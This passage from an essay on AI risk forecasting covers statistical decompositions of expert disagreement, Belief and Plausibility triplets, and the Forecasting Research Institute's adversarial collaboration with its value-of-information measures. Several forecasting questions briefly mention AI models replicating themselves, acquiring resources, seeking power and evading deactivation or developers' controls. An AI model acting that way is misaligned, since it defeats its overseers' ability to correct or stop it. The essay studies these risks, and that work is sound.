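The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August forecasts assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the forecasters had not all made the same assumption about the pace of development. Fixing this assumption removes scenario uncertainty from the forecast. In the example with models A, B and C, if only the column without a slowdown is kept, models account for 86% of the variance and luck for 14%. A reader who compares such a forecast with an unconditional one, such as the LEAP panel's, may mistake a difference in assumptions for a disagreement about technology.

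To restore the missing part, someone has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay each model's date. In the example, scenarios make up 15% of the variance if the probability of a slowdown is 50%, and 8% if it is 10%. That probability cannot be calculated from the equations. It depends partly on whether governments and companies heed warnings such as the November update, which calls for a pause.

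In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI develops, and that forecasters are much worse at predicting these than technical progress. The main example is Kokotajlo's earlier forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which the technical predictions mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. If this pattern continues, the scenario share of the spread in timeline forecasts will grow as technical questions are answered, even if the chance of a slowdown stays the same.

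## Dividing disagreement about the chance of catastrophe

A timeline forecast usually gives a range of dates, and the width of the range shows how unsure the forecaster is. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a single number, such as 20%, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. The law of total variance still applies to this number, but the result is easier to misread than it is for dates.

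### The variance of a yes-or-no event

Let Y be 1 if a catastrophe happens by 2100 and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who gives it a probability of p, the mean of Y is p and the variance is

Var(Y) = p(1 − p)

The variance is zero at 0% and 100%, and highest at 50%, where it is 0.25. An estimate of 20% gives a variance of 0.16, whatever the reasons behind it.

If we treat the estimates of 20% and 0.12% from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration as the views of two equally weighted experts, their average is 10.06%.

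| Term | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the experts | ((0.2 − 0.0012) / 2)² | 0.0099 | 11% |
| Within the experts | (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.0012 × 0.9988) / 2 | 0.0806 | 89% |
| Total | 0.1006 × 0.8994 | 0.0905 | 100% |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 167, yet disagreement makes up only a ninth of the variance. The rest is uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, which would remain even if both experts agreed on 10%. Almost all of this within term comes from the first expert, because the second is nearly certain that the catastrophe won't happen.

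It would be a mistake to conclude that 89% of the uncertainty is beyond the reach of research. Let q be the probability that an expert would give after learning everything there is to learn. The expert doesn't know q yet, but has beliefs about it. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive a formula for image classifiers that holds for any yes-or-no event:

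Var(Y) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

The first term measures chance and the second measures ignorance. Suppose one person is sure that q is 20%, as if a catastrophe depended on the roll of a five-sided die. All of this person's variance comes from chance. Another person thinks some unknown fact about AI makes catastrophe either inevitable or impossible, and thinks there is a 20% probability that it is inevitable. For this person q is either 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and all of the variance comes from ignorance. Both people would answer 20% in a survey, and both would fall under "within" in the table above.

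Even an expert's reported beliefs about q are only a rough guide to what research could achieve. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the chance term is only an estimate, based on current beliefs, of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. In their experiments with very simple models, such estimates were often far off when the model had seen little data. They also point out that the reducible part depends on which data someone will collect.

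### Variance or entropy

Variance is not the only measure that divides cleanly. Another is entropy, the average surprise. The surprise at an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in bits, so an outcome with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit and one with a probability of 25% carries 2. For a yes-or-no event the average is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The part due to disagreement is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the experts' entropies. The average probability of 10.06% has an entropy of 0.471 bits. The experts' own entropies are 0.722 and 0.013 bits, which average 0.368. The difference is 0.103 bits, or 22% of the total, twice the share calculated using variance.

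Neither figure is wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that each measure follows from a way of penalizing bad forecasts. The penalty is the squared error for variance and the surprise for entropy. If the catastrophe happened, the expert who said 20% would have a squared error of 0.64 and a surprise of 2.3 bits, while the one who said 0.12% would have a squared error of 0.998 and a surprise of 9.7 bits. Entropy therefore gives more weight to differences between small probabilities than variance does.

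The choice between variance and entropy matters more for rarer events. If both estimates were ten times lower, at 2% and 0.012%, they would still differ by a factor of 167, but the share from disagreement would fall to 1% by variance and only to 12% by entropy. A low share by variance therefore doesn't show that experts nearly agree about a rare catastrophe.

Sale and colleagues favor variance, partly because its ignorance term stays the same when every probability rises by the same amount. For catastrophes this looks more like a drawback, since a government should care more about the gap between 0.12% and 20% than the gap between 40.12% and 60%. An analyst can avoid the dispute by reporting both shares next to the original estimates.

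### What a second question adds

To find out how much of an expert's 20% is ignorance, someone has to ask what it depends on. One candidate is the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Suppose the first expert answers as follows:

| Alignment is | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 68% |
| Easy | 75% | 4% |

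The weighted average is 17% + 3% = 20%, so the answers fit the original estimate. The variance due to not knowing the difficulty is

0.25 × (0.68 − 0.20)² + 0.75 × (0.04 − 0.20)² = 0.0768

This is 48% of the expert's variance of 0.16 (by entropy, 44%). The variance of the two experts together now has four parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the experts | 0.0099 | 11% |
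| First expert's ignorance about difficulty | 0.0384 | 42% |
| Rest of the first expert's uncertainty | 0.0416 | 46% |
| Second expert's uncertainty | 0.0006 | 1% |

The remaining 46% is not necessarily all chance either. Suppose the expert thinks that, if alignment is hard, the risk is 40% if companies test their systems thoroughly before release and 96% if they don't, and considers the two equally likely. Learning what companies will do would remove another 12% of this expert's variance, which is scenario uncertainty because companies can choose whether to test. Accounting for further questions can shrink the remainder but not enlarge it, so the remainder is an upper limit on the share due to chance.

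Research could not remove the full 48% in practice, because that figure assumes a study that shows for certain whether alignment is hard or easy. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case would remove only 14% of the variance. If alignment turned out to be hard, the expert's variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.22, because the estimate would move from 20% to 68%, which is closer to 50%.

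### How to elicit conditional estimates

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee first gave an overall estimate, then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. For each event, they gave a new estimate assuming it happened.

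An event such as "AI starts to seek power" is too vague to forecast, so the researchers rewrote the interviewees' ideas as questions with exact conditions. The question about power-seeking resolves yes only if, by 2050, such behavior means developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million. "Alignment is hard" would need similarly exact conditions before anyone could use it in a survey.

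Write U for the catastrophe and C for the event. Three answers determine the fourth:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / (1 − P(C))

Suppose someone gives 5% for the catastrophe, 20% for the event, and 40% for the catastrophe if the event happens. The chance of both is then 8%, which is more than the 5% they gave for the catastrophe, and the formula gives −3.75%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, at first, so their survey checked for it and asked people to revise.

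Calculating the fourth number also magnifies small errors. If the expert in the example had put the overall risk at 18% instead of 20%, the calculated risk with easy alignment would be 1.3% instead of 4%, and at 22% it would be 6.7%. It is safer to ask for all four numbers and let the expert resolve any mismatch.

Discussion can help if people answer alone first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts practice on calibration exercises, make individual estimates, and then discuss them with superforecasters, who probe their reasons. The same experts estimate every part of a model, since thinking about one part helps with the others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a process in which experts see the group's anonymized answers and can then revise their own. It also warns that a recent, widely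 reported failure can make experts overestimate similar risks.

### How conditional estimates go wrong

People's estimates of the parts often don't match their estimate of the whole. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people about three decisions, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants estimated the chance that she would call one, her chance of success if she did, and the lowest chance of success at which she would call it. About 30% of the direct estimates were on the opposite side of 50% from what the other two answers implied, and 64% of participants had at least one mismatch. When participants could revise their direct estimates, only about 13% of the inconsistent ones became consistent. Some mismatches may be reasonable, since politicians don't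 always act on their chances of success, but the low rate of correction suggests that reflection alone is not enough to make people's estimates consistent.

AI models used in place of experts have similar problems. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models committed the conjunction fallacy and gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that did not add up to 100%.

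Longer chains of questions are harder to estimate because the answers can depend on one another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the chance of catastrophe into four components and notes that there are no precedents to calibrate them against. If a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is about 6%. This rises to about 26% if each step after the first has a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models treat such steps as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating these connections is laborious, since 5 quantities have 10 pairs and 10 quantities have 45. Participants in the workshop behind the paper were therefore skeptical of very detailed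 models, which can look more accurate than their inputs allow.

The rule for combining the parts of an estimate can matter more than the parts themselves. *My P(doom) Is 17.42%, Here's Why* goes through 11 claims about AI risk, arrives at 42.22%, and lowers this to 17.42% to allow for other considerations. The final figure is higher than the forecaster's earlier one, mostly because the forecaster changed how to make that last adjustment. The old method, which the forecaster now calls completely wrong, had reduced the risk by more than a factor of ten.

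People who disagree may also reject each other's questions. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* observes that they often divide up the problem differently, and suggests putting one's own numbers into the other person's structure. Suppose the second expert accepts the question about alignment and gives a 1% chance that it is hard, with a 9% risk of catastrophe, and a 99% chance that it is easy, with a 0.03% risk. Together these give the original 0.12%. The first expert's 20% would fall to 4.6% if they adopted only the second's odds on difficulty, and to 2.3% if they adopted only the second's two risks. Agreeing about difficulty would leave much of the gap, because the experts also disagree about how dangerous hard alignment would be. This comparison is impossible if the second expert thinks "hard" and "easy" are the wrong categories.

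Consistent answers can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, especially over decades. The first of their questions won't resolve until 2030.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, thinks experts should stop putting everything into one probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the source of the example of the half-hidden die, argues that ignorance is by far the largest part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and that probability is better suited to chance. Each expert would instead give a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

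Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Belief measures the evidence for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is 100% minus the evidence against one. In a trial, for example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury has 80% Belief in the person's guilt but not 20% Belief in their innocence, because an unreliable accusation is evidence of neither.

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

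p = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.2, 0.8, 0] and [0.001, 0.004, 0.995] both give a 20% chance of catastrophe. The Plausibility is 20% for the first, where the expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe, and 99.6% for the second, where the expert knows almost nothing.

Two experts with the same Belief could even give probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, if their triplets were [0.0006, 0.0024, 0.997] and [0.0006, 0.4994, 0.5] respectively. They would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn gives a similar example but doubts that it describes the real groups. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought large changes tend to be slow, so their Beliefs probably differ too.

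Converting to a probability also requires an assumption. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the unseen evidence would resemble what the expert has already seen. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, the pignistic probability, which divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. The choice of method matters more when the expert is more ignorant. For the die, Lohn's formula gives 33%, and the pignistic probability is the 42% calculated earlier. For the triplet [0.001, 0.004, 0.995], which is almost all ignorance, Lohn's formula gives 20% and the pignistic probability is almost 50%.

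### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A gives a 15% chance of catastrophe and expert B gives 20%, and an analyst considers each of them 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies A's 0.15 and 0.85 by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7]. B's triplet is [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The next step, in an example from Lohn, is to multiply every part of one triplet by every part of the other:

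| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: none (0.24) | B: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.045) | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| A: none (0.255) | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, none | 0.1785, none |
| A: ignorance (0.7) | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, none | 0.4900, ignorance |

Where one expert is ignorant, we use the other's evidence. The cells add up to 0.076 for catastrophe, 0.408 for none, 0.490 for ignorance and 0.026 for conflict. Yager's rule, one of two common ways to deal with the conflict, adds it to ignorance, which gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. The other, Dempster's rule, removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Under either rule, Belief is about 8% and Plausibility is just under 60%.

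The combined Belief is higher than either expert's own because both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, which AI experts rarely are. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the matching parts, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.700], whose Belief lies between the two experts'.

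The rules nearly agree here because the conflict is small. They diverge for experts who contradict each other and admit no ignorance. These are the results for the estimates of 20% and 0.12%:

| Method | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 10% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.7% |
| Dempster's rule | 0.03% |
| Yager's rule | Belief 0.02%, Plausibility 20% |

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert because it counts their estimates as separate evidence against a catastrophe. The simple average is more than 300 times as high, so the choice of method affects the result more than the choice of expert. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the two estimates as ignorance. If an analyst then splits that ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the result is the simple average.

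Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can lead to paradoxes, and cites a critique by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Zadeh's best-known example involves two doctors, but it can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that the worst AI disaster of the century will be a loss of control and 1% certain that it will be an engineered pandemic. Another is 99% certain that it will be a war and 1% certain that it will be a pandemic. The pandemic is the only cause they both consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns it a probability of 100%, although both experts consider it very unlikely. Allowing for some ignorance avoids this result. If the analyst considers each expert 90% reliable, the same rule gives about 47% to loss of control, 47% to war and 1% to a pandemic.

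### Whether probability suits AI risk

Lohn still wants policymakers to ask for probabilities, but some critics go further. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis whom Lohn quotes, would remove probability from the definition of risk. Defenders reply that these probabilities are only degrees of belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that the theory behind them requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. That makes the probabilities legitimate, but it isn't a reason to trust them. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues more practically that numbers let people say what they expect more precisely and stake their reputations on it.

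Bayesians, who update their degrees of belief on evidence, also have a technical reply. A person can express ignorance with a distribution over q, the probability they would give if they knew everything. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work roughly like counts of past cases in which the event did and did not happen:

Mean of q = a / (a + b)

Share of variance due to ignorance = 1 / (a + b + 1)

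With a = 1 and b = 4, the mean is 20% and ignorance makes up 17% of the variance. With a = 200 and b = 800, the mean is still 20%, but ignorance makes up only 0.1% of the variance. One more occurrence of the event would raise the first estimate to 33% and the second to 20.1%. The distribution therefore shows how easily evidence could change someone's mind, which a single probability does not. This version is more useful for events that can recur, such as an AI system evading its developers' controls, than for extinction, which has no repeated cases to count.

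The objection to this reply is that a distribution always implies some knowledge. Someone who considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely seems to know nothing, yet under the formula only a third of their variance counts as ignorance. If they were instead sure that q is either 0 or 1, with even odds, all of it would. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) traces this to a general difficulty of representing a lack of knowledge with probabilities. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) therefore prefers a lower and an upper probability, and calls it unrealistic to expect data to turn complete ignorance into a single number that is both precise and reliable.

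But Belief and Plausibility don't do away with such assumptions. If experts A and B admit no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines their estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and independent evidence lowered their estimates. If they had started at 10%, the evidence would have raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, and Bayes' theorem would combine them into 28%. Dempster's rule therefore has a 50% starting point built in, which a Bayesian would have to state.

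Decisions also require a way to handle the gap between Belief and Plausibility. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. In the worked example, Belief and Plausibility are both above 5%, so the choice is clear. With a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%, a government would adopt the measure if it acted on Plausibility but not if it acted on Belief. The decision then depends on how cautious the government wants to be, which the two numbers don't determine.

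The questions are therefore the strongest part of Lohn's proposal. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. Experts have had less practice with these questions than with probabilities, so their answers may be less accurate, but Lohn values the questions mainly for making risks easier to understand and communicate. The questions are also easy to add to a survey. They do not show how much of the ignorance is reducible, because an expert's I also reflects missing evidence that nobody could obtain in time. Separating the reducible part requires also asking experts what evidence is missing and when someone could obtain it.

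## Measuring how much a crux would change minds

The estimates of 20% and 0.12% come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people on both sides what would change their minds. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, with moderators, to find out why. The participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and the researchers calculated how far each answer would move the participants' estimates on average.

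### How the study worked

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Because the institute chose people from two ends of the debate, the gap between the groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

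Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This very strict definition explains only part of the gap, since the medians were 32% and 1% for an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years.

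| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited regulation or the attention AI risk was getting from the public and policymakers after OpenAI released GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

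The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not happen.

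### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much learning the answer to a question would change one person's belief, on average. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the difference between two probabilities p and q with

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the extra surprise, on average, for someone who believes q when the right probability is p. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then

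VOI = P(C) × D[P(U | C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U | not C), P(U)]

This is also how much the person expects the entropy of their forecast to fall. The study uses base-10 logarithms, so its figures are about 0.3 times what they would be in bits.

Suppose someone gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and considers a crux 20% likely. If it comes true, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%, as it has to be if the forecasts are consistent. For this person

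VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

For a forecast of 25%, the maximum VOI is 0.244, which is the VOI of a question whose answer would show for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The crux's VOI is about 5% of that maximum.

One skeptic noticed during the study that their own forecast broke the rule about averages. They saw a roughly even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They concluded that their current forecast was too low and raised it tenfold.

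The crux in the example removes 4.7% of the variance, about the same as its percentage of the maximum VOI. The two measures differ more for a skeptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% if a crux came true and to 0.4% if it didn't. If the crux again has a 20% chance of coming true, it provides 9.5% of the maximum VOI but removes only 1.4% of the variance. Rosenberg and colleagues based VOI on logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

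The two examples are meant to resemble typical participants. For each person's own best question, the median share of the maximum was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of more than 30 rough answers tends to favor overestimates.

No single question resolving by 2030 scored as high for a whole group. The best one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030, which scored a median of 2.4% of the maximum. The best one for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk at 5% or more, which scored a median of 1.2%. Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, probably because that would suggest new evidence had appeared. Such a crux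 gives researchers little to work on, because they can't tell from it what the evidence would be.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

A question can have a low VOI even when one possible answer would change a forecast a great deal. The median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening, so the question's VOI was close to zero. The size of the change is therefore worth considering alongside the VOI when choosing which warning signs to watch for.

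### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the gap between their beliefs would shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. The study measures the disagreement between forecasts a and b by applying D in both directions:

J[a, b] = D[a, b] + D[b, a]

VOD = J now − [w × J if C + (1 − w) × J if not C]

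Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. Its odds are the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of their two odds. If the VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux, and the two people should disagree less after learning the answer. If it is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and they should disagree more.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, some version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other on the list.

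The study calls the skeptic in the median pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes w 22.2%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

The weighted average of the last two values of J is 0.4665, so the VOD is 0.0263, or about 5.3% of the pair's disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a narrowing from 22.7 points to 21.48, which matches a 5.35% cut. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about one point by either method.

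If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael both become more worried, but Yael much more so, and the gap between them grows. If evaluators don't find the abilities, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks. The average change in the gap is small partly because these two outcomes offset each other.

### Why some cruxes converge and others diverge

The expected narrowing depends on whose probability for the crux one uses. With Blake's 15%, the average later gap is 20.9 points. With Yael's 31.5%, it is 22.7, exactly what it is now. The reason is that, by their own probabilities, people expect their forecasts to stay the same on average. An expected narrowing can therefore come only from disagreement about how likely the crux is. In percentage points:

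Narrowing = (p_Y − w)(y₁ − y₀) − (p_B − w)(b₁ − b₀)

Here p_Y and p_B are Yael's and Blake's probabilities for the crux. Yael's forecast is y₁ if the crux comes true and y₀ if it does not, and b₁ and b₀ are Blake's forecasts in the same two cases. Yael's part is (0.315 − 0.222) × 11.1, or 1.0 point, and Blake's part is negligible. If both had given the crux the same probability, the expected narrowing would be zero, however much each would learn from the answer. Flint and Riley put the chance of the same finding at 1% and 55% respectively, and for them answering the question would remove 23% of the disagreement.

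Because most skeptics' forecasts would hardly move, the direction usually depends on the concerned participant. A crux converges when the concerned person considers bad news more likely than the skeptic does, and diverges when they consider good news more likely. The median answers mostly follow this pattern:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Median share of disagreement removed |
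|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| International agreements pause AI development for six months | 5% | 3% | −1.5% |
| The US adopts at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | −7.1% |
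| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

The last question was the most divergent. In its median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and would move to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they did not. Claire's forecast was practically zero and would stay there either way. The expected gap therefore grows from 30 percentage points to about 33. Part of this increase comes from how the study combines the pair's probabilities that the researchers would become less worried. Riley's was 20% and Claire's 1%, and the study used a compromise of just under 5%, which is much closer to Claire's. Using Riley's 20%, the expected gap would not change.

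The ranking of the questions by VOI is also uncertain, because each group had only 11 members. Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random many times to see which rankings held up. A few of the highest did, but most of the others could be due to chance.

### Four possible explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other. At the end, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that skeptics see extinction as requiring many steps, and the skeptics knew that the concerned group considers alignment hard and progress fast. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The full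 report describes the evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can list an argument without fully understanding it.

Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. By the study's measures, any one near-term crux could account for roughly 5–10% of it. This fits the earlier tournament, where experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments but still disagreed about extinction. Under the formula for narrowing, people who agree about what will happen by 2030 cannot expect those events to narrow their disagreement.

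The groups differed much more about the long term. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for instance because of its cost or a deliberate decision.

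The study also included questions about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or very low human well-being, whether caused by AI itself or by people misusing it.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

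The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate questions need not add up to the overall median. The two groups' totals of 40% and 30% are close, but they are for a broader question than existential catastrophe by 2100. On that narrower question, the final estimates differed by a factor of 167, or 20 percentage points. Including less extreme outcomes reduces the factor to 4.6 but widens the gap to 27 points. Extending the period to 1,000 years then reduces the factor to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The groups therefore agree that AI could eventually go badly wrong, but still disagree about whether it will do so this century, which is what matters for current policy.

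Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected deeper differences in how the groups think about the future. One concerned participant described them as two styles of reasoning, "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the steps that lead to survival. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The choice of default can therefore matter more than any individual estimate.

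The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the summary disagreed about what this meant. One asked whether the group trusted such arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only for AI would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue. A third accepted this but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against them. The study can't settle the disagreement because its questions were only about AI.

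### What a small expected narrowing means

If the best question would close only about 5% of the gap, the dispute may be mostly irreducible by 2030. Blake and Yael would still be 19 points apart after the answer that brings them closer, which supports this. But VOD measures how participants predict they would react, and there are reasons to doubt those predictions.

The median concerned participant in the study gave a 20% chance of catastrophe if the US government adopted at least four of the new AI policies the study asked about, and 22.9% if it did not. Yet during the two-month project, the three participants who cited regulation or public attention lowered their forecasts by 3, 5 and 30 points. People may be poor judges of how they will react to events, partly because a hypothetical question leaves out the details that make a real event persuasive.

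More time to think also changed the answers. In the ten-minute version of the question about two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from being a reason for more concern to a reason for less. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The same person's overall forecast could also differ from question to question because participants revised their forecasts along the way, according to *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's archive of the study's data.

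The questions had weaknesses. The one about dangerous abilities requires several abilities at once, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that some would be much harder than others for a model that depends on specialized hardware. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be good news because it would show that evaluators can detect dangerous abilities in time, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Participants might have answered more consistently if the question had specified how evaluators found the abilities and whether developers could still contain the model.

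Participants also judged each crux separately, so it is unknown how much everything that happens by 2030 could change their views. If ten unrelated questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. The true figure would be lower because real cruxes overlap. For example, a model that can replicate itself is probably also good at improving AI software.

The short horizon is another possible reason, because 2030 was only seven years away and the catastrophe question runs to 2100. One question looked further ahead, asking whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum VOI, but it was also a divergent crux, which would increase the median pair's disagreement by 5.3%. Participants still disagreed about what such growth would mean, with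 ten expecting a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no effect.

A skeptic's expected change also has a strict upper limit. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. This holds even if strong evidence is coming. To allow for this, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. The median VOI for the evaluators' finding rose about 120-fold. If the concerned group is right about how likely that finding is, the skeptics will learn far more from it than they expect.

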